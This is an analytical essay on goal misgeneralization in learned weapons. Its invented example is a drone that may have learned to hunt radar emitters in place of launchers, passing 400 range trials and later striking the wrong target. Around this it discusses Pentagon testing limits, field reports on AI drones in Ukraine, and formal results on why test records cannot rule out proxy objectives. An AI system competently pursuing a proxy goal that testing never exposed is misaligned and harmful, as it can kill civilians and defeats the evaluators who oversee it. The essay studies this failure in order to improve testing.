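# Whether a learned weapon's objective will hold when it moves from the test range to combat

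## Learned objectives, test ranges and the question they raise

Before taking a new weapon to war, armed forces fire it at targets on a test range (land, sea, airspace or a simulation reserved for trials under controlled conditions) and run exercises in which their own troops play the enemy. For most of the history of weapons testing, the weapon followed a design that engineers could inspect, and the trials checked that it did so reliably. A weapon that has learned its behaviour through machine learning, however, may produce the right result on the range by following a rule its designers never wanted. Under other conditions, the same rule may produce a different result, even though the weapon is just as skilled.

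Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Officials deciding whether to issue a weapon to troops need to know whether combat is likely to trigger the problem and whether any earlier trial could have caught it.

### How a weapon comes to have a learned objective

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules for making decisions. If a missile's code steers it toward the strongest heat source in view, an engineer can read that rule and work out what the missile will do when there are two heat sources. Machine learning replaces some of this code with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training program adjusts. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's procedures for the operational testing of AI, similarly distinguishes conventional systems, whose logic programmers code by hand, from AI-enabled systems,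 which derive theirs from patterns in training data.

Two forms of training matter most here. In supervised learning, engineers supply examples with the right answers, such as thousands of photographs labeled "launcher" or "truck", and the training program adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. In reinforcement learning, engineers supply a scoring rule instead of right answers. The system acts, usually in a simulator, and the rule returns a number, the reward, after each action. The training program then changes the network so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The result is a policy, the learned rule the system uses to turn observations into actions.

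*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward as a function R: S × A × S → ℝ, which takes the situation before an action, the action and the situation after it, and returns a number. For a weapon, the function could simply return 1 when the right target goes from intact to destroyed and 0 at every other step.

Even if such a reward is entirely correct, the policy can learn the wrong objective, because the reward shapes it only through the situations that occur in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training as a search through a family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. If two functions both score well there but behave differently on other data, the scores don't determine which one training produces. That depends on the network's inductive biases (its tendency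 to settle on some solutions before others) and on chance factors such as its random starting values.

This problem differs from a badly written reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that humans rewarded for grasping a ball, and that learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked like it was grasping. A better scoring method would have fixed the claw, but it does not help when the scoring was already right and the training situations were too alike to settle which goal the system should pursue.

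According to Langosco and colleagues, a proxy objective can do damage in this way only if two conditions hold. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in a new setting, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions weak enough that almost any real-world problem will meet them, though meeting them does not guarantee that the system learns the proxy. That is more likely when the proxy is simpler to learn than the intended objective or gives more frequent feedback. Awkwardly for weapons developers, a poorly trained system cannot fail in this way, because it has no robust skills to misdirect.

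Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained with a correct signal stays competent under new conditions but pursues a proxy objective, a different aim that produced the same results as the intended one in training and testing. In a capability failure, the system performs its intended task badly. A drone that gets lost in fog has suffered a capability failure, while one that flies expertly through the fog to the wrong target may have misgeneralized its goal.

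Saying that a drone has an "objective" need not imply that it wants anything. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a system's behaviour if an observer can view that behaviour as performing the task well. Under their definition, the system need not represent the goal internally.

Developers would naturally fix a capability failure by making the policy more skilled, but Ngo and colleagues point out that a policy that plans with a better model of the world, while still scoring its plans by a biased standard, will pursue the wrong end more competently. Langosco and colleagues add that competent pursuit of a wrong goal can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas incompetence leads only to accidents. That contrast is weaker for weapons than for the video-game agents they studied, because an armed drone that malfunctions can also kill people.

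### What ranges and tests are for

The Pentagon has more than 500 test and training ranges, 23 of them major facilities, according to the National Academies' *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021). They cover land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A range lets testers repeat a trial, measure it closely and keep bystanders away. The system dates from the Second World War and the years after it. At a workshop in January 2021, Raymond O'Toole, then the Pentagon's acting head of operational testing, said the ranges had not kept pace with adversaries' capabilities.

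American practice separates developmental testing from operational testing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) describes the first as checking that a system meets its design requirements and the second as checking that it meets its operational intent. A developmental test of a drone might measure how far away it can detect a vehicle or how well it holds course in wind. An operational test would give the drone to an ordinary unit and check whether the unit can do its job with it.

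The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines the second kind as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". The same law provides for a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office Congress created in 1983. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and may take concerns straight to the Secretary of Defense. The Director may advise on developmental testing but not run it.

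Operational testing comes closer to the intended objective because testers judge the outcome of the mission, not only whether the weapon met its specifications. But a weapon that has learned a proxy objective can still produce the right outcome in the conditions tested. Realistic weather, terrain and crew fatigue will not expose the proxy unless the test also varies the particular factor on which the proxy and the intended objective differ.

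### A drone with 400 good trials

In an invented example, an air force trains a drone to destroy air-defence launchers, vehicles that carry surface-to-air missiles and, in this case, their own radar. The drone has a camera and a radar receiver. It learns its policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward of 1 for each launcher destroyed and 0 for anything else, so the reward is correct. The air force then flies 400 trials on a range, in different terrain and at different hours, and the drone destroys the launcher in all 400. The launcher's radar is switched on in every trial, as it was in the simulator.

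The drone may have learned to strike launchers, or it may have learned to strike radar emitters, which would have earned the same reward and the same 400 successes. The second possibility is of some concern because a strong radio signal is an easier cue than the outline of a truck under a camouflage net. If an enemy crew switches off its radar and parks under some trees, a drone with the intended objective will search for the vehicle, but one that learned to target emitters will fly past it. It may then attack a civilian airport with a working radar further on, even though its navigation and aim still work perfectly.

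The two groups of researchers distinguish failures of objective from failures of capability differently. Langosco and colleagues call a failure one of objective if the system acts in a goal-directed way but earns little of the intended reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they test by asking whether a little extra tuning would produce good performance. If a drone had never learned to recognise a silent launcher, they would class its failure as one of capability. The example therefore assumes that the drone could hit silent launchers after brief retraining, but an evaluator would have to find out whether a real system could.

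### The claim about combat

*Off Target*, a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, argues that problems of this kind are likely to appear in war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it in March 2026. The paper is about misalignment, a broader term for any case in which an AI system pursues objectives other than the intended ones, including reward loopholes and deliberate deception. According to the paper, a misaligned system can look good in testing because its wrong objective happens to produce correct-looking behaviour there. Conflict is full of friction, deception and rapid change, and so "can be uniquely prone to novel or out-of-distribution scenarios". Enemies will also be trying to disrupt the AI. Latent misalignment might therefore be more likely to surface in war than elsewhere.

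The argument is plausible, but CNAS is right to hedge it. CNAS offers no experiment or combat record for this step, and notes elsewhere in the paper that research on whether military settings make models more prone to misbehave is limited. Most of its evidence concerns large language models rather than weapons. Weapons that passed their tests were also failing in combat long before any of them could learn, so failure in the unfamiliar conditions of war does not by itself suggest that a weapon learned the wrong objective.

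It helps to split the argument into three claims, since evidence could support one and count against another:

1. The shift from range to combat cannot be avoided.
2. The shift brings out wrong objectives, and not only poor performance.
3. No test before fielding can reveal those objectives.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports the idea that the shift is unavoidable. It warns that machine-learning performance cannot be guaranteed, because training data are finite and the future is uncertain, "especially in adversarial applications". It puts the number of possible combinations of conditions and scenarios in the billions to trillions. Troops also change what a weapon is used for after testing ends. Designers built the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for static targets such as buildings, and its users later worked out how to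 hit moving vehicles with it.

But a difference between range and combat matters here only if it would make the drone act differently under one objective than under another. A desert the drone has never flown over is a distribution shift (a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use), but it is harmless in this respect if every launcher in the desert has its radar on. The features that cause trouble are those that stayed constant in training without anyone deciding that they should. One example Shah and colleagues give is the absence of a major world war.

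Enemy interference, which CNAS cites in support of its argument, may weaken the claim about objectives. Heavy jamming, smoke or damage can leave a drone circling or on the ground, which is a capability failure. A change reveals a wrong objective only if it breaks the link between launcher and radar signal without impairing the drone's ability to fly and aim, as switching off a radar does. How many wartime surprises are this selective is an empirical question. Shah and colleagues left a version of it for future work, asking what fraction of the features held fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when varied.

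The absolute claim about testing above goes further than CNAS does. CNAS says that misalignment can be invisible during development and that the situation that would reveal it may not arise until real use. But it also recommends building test environments that realistically replicate national security systems and operating conditions, which implies that testing can help. In the drone's case, a single trial against a silent launcher might have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to run it. A version of the claim that is harder to refute is that testers cannot know which such trials they have failed to think of.

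If the shift from test range to combat produces only capability failures, familiar reliability testing is the right response. If it produces wrong objectives that a well-chosen trial would expose, the tests need to be better designed. Combat is the first real test of a weapon's objective only if all three claims hold for that weapon.

### Which military systems the question covers

Whether a weapon has a learned objective depends on where its behaviour came from, which is separate from how much freedom it has. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon can run entirely on hand-written rules, in which case it has no learned objective.

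The question arises in full for learned policies, like the invented drone's, and for agents that use large language models to plan and carry out tasks, because training has shaped how these systems choose their actions. Official test procedure is also thinnest for these systems. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, as issued in December 2024, concentrates on supervised learning and expressly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI. The department planned to update it when test procedures for those techniques matured.

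Many systems combine learned components with hand-written rules, and the question applies to them in part. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a ground vehicle in which a learned component interprets the camera images while navigation software follows complex hand-written rules. Such a recogniser chooses no actions, but it can still learn a stand-in for what it is meant to recognise. The guidebook gives the example of a vision component that triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. If a scripted attack routine uses a recogniser that has learned "radar signal" in place of "launcher", the weapon will behave much like the drone with the wrong objective.

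The cases are still worth distinguishing for two reasons. First, engineers can read the scripted part and bound the consequences of a mistaken label. Second, Langosco and colleagues observe that in supervised learning it is difficult to separate a failure of capability from a failure of goal, so calling the recogniser's error a wrong objective may be more a choice of words than a finding.

Much of what militaries use today seems to lie toward this partial end. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) mentions reports of "basic autonomy" guiding drones in Ukraine. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces use for targeting, has relied mainly on computer vision since its development began in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but it has recently added frontier language models. Maven sped up targeting in the war in Iran, where US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first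 38 days.

Maven advises people and does not fire weapons itself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *AI Decision Support Systems* that misalignment in such tools can still affect decisions to use force, even where a human formally remains in control. Neither Pentagon document covers a language model in that role, because the manual leaves out generative AI and the guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not physically act.

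## Describing how combat will differ from the range

An evaluator judging the launcher-hunting drone can begin by listing how combat will differ from its 400 range trials. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists many possible differences, including sun angle, snow, wildlife, bystanders and other radio traffic. Such a list could go on indefinitely, and the evaluator would still have to work out what to do about each item.

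It is useful to sort the differences between the range and combat by cause, because the cause largely determines whether anyone can remove a difference before the weapon is used in combat. Some features of combat are missing from a range because nobody has paid to include them, some because safety rules or the law forbid them, and others because they are secret or have not happened yet.

### Differences that money could remove

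According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its fiscal year 2024 report, no American range had enough radio emitters, or enough kinds of them, to imitate the jammers of an equally advanced enemy. The units that play the enemy in the air had too few aircraft with modern radars and jammers. The Navy was testing torpedoes against American countermeasures, which work differently from foreign ones. Its supersonic target missile could not fly the evasive paths of the weapons it stood in for.

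Two of the shortfalls are directly relevant to the drone. DOT&E wants ranges to have enough movable vehicle shells to represent enemy air-defence units accurately, including their coatings and camouflage nets. It also found that most radar emulators reproduce only the signal that a threat radar sends out, not the processing that a real radar uses to track its target and resist jamming. A trial against such an emulator shows how the drone responds to a signal that does not change in response to the drone's actions.

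The Pentagon could buy most of this equipment, but it would have to keep buying more. DOT&E reports that adversaries develop new threats faster than the department builds accurate models of them. Recent programs for electronic warfare aboard ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. A year later, DOT&E still reported gaps in testing for long-range weapons, air and missile defence, cyber operations and the electromagnetic spectrum. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, staff cuts had also reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests.

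### Differences that safety and law impose

Range safety rules prohibit flying target missiles straight at a crewed warship, so the Navy tests close-in defences on a decommissioned destroyer steered by remote control. With enough money, testers can work around some safety limits this way, but legal limits can be harder to avoid. DOT&E notes that aviation regulations sometimes prevent frequent, simultaneous jamming and spoofing of GPS across several ranges.

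Safety rules can also alter the weapon under test. The Navy usually sets an unarmed torpedo to pass above or below the target submarine, so the final approach and impact go untested. Euromaidan Press, summarizing reporting by the German magazine *Spiegel*, says that Arx Robotics, a Munich company, had trouble at the front with the kill switches that civilian safety rules require on German army equipment.

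However large its budget, a trial cannot put real civilians in front of a live weapon or give the soldiers playing the enemy a reason to fear for their lives. Dummies and actors can stand in for them, but a learned system may pick up on the differences between a dummy and a person.

### Differences that secrecy hides

The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that no realistic data exist on how adversaries would behave in a future conflict, and that adversary nations conceal information and mislead American observers. Better intelligence would help, but the guidebook calls intelligence data inherently uncertain.

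The testers' own side also has secrets to protect, and security rules keep the Navy and Air Force from running certain tests on open ranges. Partly for this reason, they have been adding weapons to the Joint Simulation Environment, a shared digital battlefield. They can run those tests in simulation, but must then rely on the simulator.

The guidebook expects that some manufacturers will also withhold key data from government evaluators, claiming the data are proprietary. Of the secret information, these data may be the easiest to obtain, since the government can demand access in the contract, and they may be the most valuable for evaluating learned objectives. An evaluator who cannot see the training data cannot check which conditions never varied in them, such as a radar that was always on.

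### Differences that lie in the future

The guidebook gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS. It was designed for a low-intensity conflict, but commanders later need it in a major war where the enemy blocks GPS. Another example is a ground vehicle designed for well-marked American roads that must then drive in Britain, on the other side of the road. Nobody had any reason to include those conditions in the original tests.

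GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) puts the average expected time to deliver a first usable version at about 12 years across 79 major American programs. A threat description written at the start of such a program is likely to be out of date by the end. The enemy will also choose some of the new conditions in combat because they defeat the weapon.

Testers cannot reproduce conditions that do not exist yet, but they can retest as conditions change. The Defense Science Board considers today's procedures generally adequate for software that recognises major enemy vehicles, because the vehicles and sensors change slowly. It says jammers against roadside bombs may need new versions within days or hours, which calls for automated tests that a human reviews. Electronic warfare systems that adapt to each other in real time change too fast for a human to test each version. They may meet situations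 that no formal test covered, so the board wants them to alert operators when incoming data differ from their training data.

The drone's inventory might include the following entries:

| How combat may differ from the 400 trials | Why the range lacks it | Could the air force remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers stand under nets, among wrecks and decoys | Money | Largely, by buying vehicle shells |
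| Civilian radars operate near the target | Law and safety | Partly, by imitating their signals |
| Crews follow drills for switching off their radars | Enemy secrecy | Partly, if intelligence is right |
| A new launcher takes its data from a radar miles away | The future | No |

Nets and wrecks would mainly make the drone's task harder. The radar drills and the distant radar are more worrying, because they mean the launcher and the signal are no longer found together.

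### Why a random sample of missions does not solve the problem

An evaluator might hope to estimate how a learned weapon will behave across all its missions by testing it on a sample of them, as pollsters estimate a country's vote by asking some of its voters. But it is hard to know what set of missions to sample from.

Let p(c) be the share of combat missions flown under conditions c, and s(c) the drone's chance of success under those conditions. The drone's success rate in combat is the sum of p(c) × s(c) over all conditions. Range tests measure a similar sum, but the testers choose the shares. Suppose the drone hits every launcher whose radar is on and none whose radar is off. It scores 100% on the range, where every radar is on. In combat, it would score 90% if enemy crews switched off their radars in a tenth of missions, and 40% if they did so in six tenths. The 400 trials provide no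 evidence about which figure is more likely.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, published a more general version of this argument in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018). The paper argues that statistical sampling will not work because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". An autonomous system's behaviour depends on its current inputs, the contents of its memory, its mission and the actions open to it. Nobody knows how often each combination will come up, even in peacetime. An adversary can also change those frequencies in response to the weapon.

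An evaluator could avoid estimating how often each condition will occur in combat by testing each kind of condition separately and reporting a success rate for each. Commanders could then supply their own guess about the enemy. This works well for radar on and radar off, once someone has thought of dividing the trials that way. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that it can work in general. They argue that the range of possible conditions is too large, and the system's responses too irregular, for standard methods of choosing varied test conditions to guarantee coverage. A system that succeeds under two similar conditions may still fail under one between them. The Pentagon's guidebook still recommends those methods, which is reasonable because testers learn more from varied conditions than from repeating the same one.

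Sparrow and colleagues do not extend the argument to systems that apply simple thresholds to a few sensors, such as anti-lock brakes, which conventional tests handle well. They also point out that armed forces already field explosives whose risk of catastrophic failure is below one in a million, a figure based on analysis because no feasible number of trials could confirm it. For complex autonomous systems, they want instruments that show whether an error arose in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. With these, an evaluator might learn whether the drone failed to see a silent launcher or saw it and flew on. In 2018, though, they called this instrumentation an open challenge.

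They also warn that in a fleet, machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If one drone has learned to hunt radar signals, every other drone that runs the same policy has learned to do so too.

### What happened when systems left familiar conditions

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well under ideal conditions. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile, viewed from the side and above. It then had to find several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Its accuracy on this second task was about 25%, while its confidence in its answers was 90%.

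The program lost capability, and nothing in Simpson's account suggests that it was skilfully recognising something other than missiles. The failure occurred in an experiment rather than in combat, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, the experiment does not show which change caused it. The program's misplaced confidence is still a problem for the alerts that the Defense Science Board wants, at least if they rely on a system's own estimate of its reliability.

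In the war in Ukraine, both sides use AI to navigate, recognise targets and guide drones to them, according to McAuliffe (2026) in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, but battlefields are not yet full of entirely autonomous drones. The HX-2, a much-discussed attack drone from the German company Helsing, can pick out targets by itself and, once a pilot has confirmed one, complete the flight autonomously.

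Helsing (2026) reported that the HX-2 drone had hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, relayed press reports of 17 hits in 17 launches at Germany's Munster training area. In Ukraine, the drone reached its target in five of 14 deployments (36%), according to internal German defence ministry information seen by Politico, whose article appears in ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). In separate front-line tests, only a quarter of the drones launched, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, which cites sources who blamed mechanical problems with the catapult.

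Helsing replied that so few flights could not support reliable conclusions. They are too few to establish the exact success rate, since five successes in 14 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%. But they do suggest a real drop. If the drone were equally likely to succeed at Munster and in Ukraine, the probability that all nine failures would occur in Ukraine would be about 1 in 10,000. The comparison still calls for caution because both counts come from leaks, the drones may not have been identical, and, according to the Kyiv Post, the German ministry said its management had not reviewed or approved a critical presentation about the HX-2.

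The reports give different causes for the failures. Politico attributed most of them to unstable video, limits in target acquisition and rigid sensor systems, rather than to Russian countermeasures. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes them to Russian jamming. In both accounts the drones lost capability, and neither describes an HX-2 that flew skillfully to the wrong target.

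A journalist who joined an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk saw similar problems. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reports that the motor failed to start, the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station, and cloud eventually forced the crew to abandon the mission. On the next deployment, in better weather, the crew hit a truck.

The crew's commander also said that the HX-2 cannot tell whether a target is already a wreck, which comes closer to describing a wrong objective. A recogniser that had learned "truck shape" instead of "working truck" would behave this way, and testing would not reveal it if the range supplied an intact target for every flight. But a wreck may look too much like a working truck through the drone's camera, which would make this a limit of capability. Shah and colleagues' test, whether a little extra tuning would produce good performance,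 could help to distinguish the two explanations. For now, a pilot still has to approve the target.

Camouflage also causes automatic targeting to fail. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that it captures less than half of targets for this reason. The same article cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These are again capability failures. They also suggest that the Defense Science Board was too relaxed about target recognition, since crews can change overnight how they hide their tanks and launchers, even if the vehicles themselves may change slowly.

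Electronic conditions change quickly too. Helsing told DW that it was adapting the HX-2 to constantly changing Russian electronic warfare, and Euromaidan Press describes engineers shifting radio frequencies in response to weekly feedback from Ukrainian forces. A range trial from the previous autumn would provide little evidence of how a weapon will behave under jamming that appeared last week.

Weapons do not always perform worse in combat than on the range. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites, in their first publicly reported combat use. DOT&E found that they guided accurately and "functioned as intended", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. However, the GBU-57 is not a learned system, and its targets were underground sites, which cannot move or switch off a signal.

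This evidence does not show that wrong objectives are rare. If a drone never leaves its catapult, no one learns what it would have attacked. Where a person confirms each target, that person may catch a bad choice before it appears in the record. A hit rate counts misses but doesn't show what the drone was pursuing when it missed.

Uses with more autonomy would be more informative, but the published accounts contain little detail. In *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, Сизов (2026) relays a developer's account of an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Drones lost contact with their operators on entering a designated area, then searched for targets and attacked on their own. The developers reported finding destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers afterwards. To judge the drones' objective, an evaluator would need to know how many attacks were mistaken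 and how many targets the drones ignored, but the account includes neither figure.

### What simulators and combat data can and cannot add

Developers can reply that the gap is narrowing. The Joint Simulation Environment is meant to recreate the first night of a war against a major power, with more threats, and more complex ones, than an open range can host. On the ranges, the Air Force and Navy have begun to combine live aircraft and ground threats with simulated weapons. A computer works out in real time which participants a missile would have destroyed and removes them from the exercise. Data from these exercises help check the simulators. GAO found that plans across the department call for more digital tools, including digital twins (virtual copies of a weapon), although the policies governing the most expensive programs largely did not require testers to use them.

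Combat data are growing as well. Сизов reports that Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to a library for training military AI. The footage covers varied weather and terrain and shows real vehicles whose crews were trying to survive.

Experience at the front also seems to improve the weapons. A Ukrainian sergeant told DW that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, did poorly at first but now hits more than half its targets around Pokrovsk. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* reports that soldiers in a Ukrainian state media feature claimed an 80% success rate for the HX-2. That is weak evidence, but it would fit a capability problem that engineers were gradually fixing. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine* reports 15 hits in 17 flights in an American trial, which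 is less informative here because it took place at a training area in Lithuania.

These tools could be decisive for the invented drone. Combat footage might show an engineer that crews switch off the launcher's radar, and a simulator can switch it off in half its runs at almost no cost. Simulation is often the cheapest way to test a difference once someone has recognised it.

But a simulator contains only what its builders put in. DOT&E reports that the Joint Simulation Environment still does not adequately represent current and future surface-to-air, air-to-air and naval threats. The Navy has no models of the foreign radars that supply targets to anti-ship missiles before launch. A simulator can also repeat the training mistake. If the engineers who trained the drone assumed that launchers always transmit, and the testers built their simulator on the same assumption, the drone will pass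 thousands of virtual trials for the same reason it passed 400 real ones.

Combat footage avoids that problem because nobody scripted it, but it covers only one war, with its own terrain, equipment and tactics, and shows only what the cameras recorded. A launcher that stayed hidden throughout may not appear in it. Footage from before a weapon's introduction also can't show how enemy crews will change their habits once the weapon is used against them.

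## Listing the objectives that a test record cannot tell apart

An evaluator can look methodically for other features like the launcher's radar by asking which objectives would have produced the same 400 successes and when those objectives would make the drone act differently.

### Four rules that fit the same 400 trials

Suppose the only things that matter about an object below the drone are whether it is a launcher and whether it is transmitting. There are then four kinds of object, and the range contained two of them. The drone attacked transmitting launchers and ignored trucks and other things that were neither launchers nor transmitting. The range had no silent launchers and no transmitting radars standing apart from a launcher.

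A rule for attacking must cover all four kinds, but the trials show only whether the drone attacks two of them. It may or may not attack each of the other two, which leaves four possible rules: attack launchers, attack radars, attack anything that is either, or attack only things that are both. All four score 400 out of 400.

The number of rules that fit the record grows very quickly as features are added. With k yes-or-no features there are 2^k kinds of object, and if the trials cover m of them, 2^(2^k − m) rules fit. Adding a third feature, such as whether the object stands near a building, raises the count from 4 to 64 if no object on the range stood near one. With ten features and still only two kinds covered, the count has 308 digits. Most of these rules are absurd, and the evaluator's job is to pick out the few that a drone might plausibly have learned.

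### The two sets an evaluator needs

Let T be the conditions in the test record and π the drone's policy. Score each objective from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result that any policy could achieve under it. Two sets then matter:

- G, the indistinguishable objectives, contains every objective under which π scores as well as it does under the intended one, in all the conditions in T.
- D, the separating conditions, contains every condition in which two members of G call for different actions.

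If every objective in G calls for the same action, watching the drone take that action rules out none of them, so a 401st trial with the radar on would leave G unchanged. For goal misgeneralization to occur, training must have produced a policy that follows a wrong objective in G, and the drone must then meet a condition in D where that objective calls for a different action than the intended objective does.

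Shah and colleagues define a training goal as any goal consistent with a model's behaviour in training. A model may have several. Under their formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is still capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with a different one. G is roughly the drone's set of training goals.

Some members of G are useless to an evaluator. For example, an objective that gives every outcome the maximum score fits any record. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases from their examples by requiring a non-trivial task on which the model comes close to the best possible score.

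Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a stricter test in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They mainly ask whether developers can train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, but part of their argument applies to training in general. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have exactly the same optimal policies in every situation available for training. This test excludes an objective that gives full marks for everything, because it would make every policy optimal. A second objective diverges substantially from the first if, in at least one possible situation, every policy that is best for the second is very poor for the first.

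These definitions imply an impossibility result for training methods that might return any policy that is optimal in the training situations. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and one that diverges substantially from it, such a method may return a policy that competently pursues the wrong objective in other situations.

The result establishes a possibility without estimating how likely it is. It also assumes that training produces optimal policies and is equally likely to produce any of them, whereas real training produces imperfect policies and is more likely to reach some solutions than others. A developer could argue that the result doesn't apply by showing that the training method tends to produce weapons that target launchers rather than radar signals, but this would require evidence from outside the 400 trials.

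The strict test misses objectives that nearly fit the record, so an evaluator should list those as well as the ones that fit it perfectly. If one simulated launcher in a thousand had been silent, the two objectives would no longer have had the same optimal policies, and the environment would not count as ambiguous under the test. Yet a policy that hunted radar signals would still have scored 99.9%.

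### What behaviour alone can rule out

Another approach is to ask which actions the observed behaviour rules out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) answers this under some generous assumptions. The agent acts as if guided by a model of cause and effect, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment, which the paper calls grounding. The observer also sees those effects and the utility that the agent is maximising, which is on a scale from 0 to 1.

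They then change the environment by fixing some feature at a value z. What matters is the preference gap, the agent's expected utility for one action, a, minus its expected utility for another, b. If even the smallest gap compatible with the observations is above zero, the agent will not choose b. When the outcome is simply success or failure and the agent has no other information about the situation, their first theorem reduces to:

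smallest gap = P_a(z, success) + P_b(z, failure) − 1

Here P_a(z, success) is the probability of finding z and success together when the agent takes action a.

For the drone, let z stand for a silent launcher, a for attacking it, and b for flying on. A gap above zero would exclude flying on. But neither probability can exceed the share of flights in which the launcher was silent, so their sum can exceed 1 only if the launcher was silent in more than half the flights on record. As that share approaches zero, the smallest gap approaches −1, its lowest possible value, and the record excludes nothing.

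Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments for patients who have started taking a second drug. The drug fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had. The smallest gap between the two treatments is −0.4 in one direction and −0.8 in the other, so the AI might choose either.

The threshold is this high because launchers that happened to be silent may have differed from the others in some hidden way. A second theorem gives tighter bounds for agents grounded in several environments, including ones where someone set the feature on purpose. If the air force had switched the radar off in some of the training runs, the results would show which action such an agent prefers in that condition. A third theorem covers an agent that learns only that some feature will behave differently, but not how. For such an agent, the smallest gap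 is −1 for every pair of actions, whatever the record contains.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the agent's objective, but the drone's evaluator is unsure of it. When Bellot and colleagues drop that assumption without replacing it, no action can be ruled out from the agent's behaviour. They then assume that the agent's objective counts an observed success as a success with a probability of at least α. The smallest gap is then at least α × P_a(z, success) − 1, and with α at 0.9 the medical bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. Neither α nor P_a(z, success) can exceed 1, so this bound is never above zero and cannot rule out an action by itself.

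For the drone, α would be the chance that its objective counts destroying a silent launcher as a success, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. Friedl and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the earlier paper, note that this relaxation considers only proxies that stay correlated with the real objective after the change.

These are worst-case limits. They describe which objectives a test record cannot rule out, not what a drone is likely to do.

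### Drawing up the list for the drone

An evaluator can build a workable list from the range log and the training configuration. The evaluator first writes down every feature that was present in every success, whether or not anyone chose it. The radar was on, the vehicle was intact, and perhaps the launcher was always the strongest emitter in the area. Each feature suggests two possible objectives, because the weapon may have learned to target anything with that feature or only launchers that have it.

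The second step is to add things that never appeared on the range, such as hospitals, because an objective that ignores them fits the record too. The evaluator then looks for a condition that separates each feature from the launcher, and writes down what each objective would have the drone do there. Part of the result might look like this:

| Condition | Intended: launchers, where a strike is allowed | Any launcher | Any radar emitter | Launchers only while transmitting |
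|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher, radar on (all 400 trials) | Strike | Strike | Strike | Strike |
| Launcher, radar off | Strike | Strike | Fly past | Fly past |
| Decoy emitter, no launcher | Ignore | Ignore | Strike the decoy | Ignore |
| Launcher, radar on, beside a hospital | Hold fire and report | Strike | Strike | Strike |

The first row is the entire range record. None of the other rows separates all four objectives alone, but together they do. The rows also differ in how serious a mistake would be. Flying past a silent launcher leaves a threat in place and striking a decoy wastes a drone, but a mistake in the last row could kill patients. A drone that attacks any launcher behaves perfectly in the first three rows but is as dangerous as the others in the fourth.

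The hospital row also shows that the reward may have been less correct than it looked. The simulator gave a reward of 1 for each launcher destroyed, and every reward was correct because no hospital ever appeared. The same rule would have given 1 for a strike beside a hospital that commanders did not want. A drone that makes such a strike has misgeneralized its goal if we judge it by the feedback it received, but if we judge it by the reward rule as written, it has done what the rule rewarded and the fault lies with the people who wrote the rule. The evaluator needs the row in either case, but the developers would have to fix different things.

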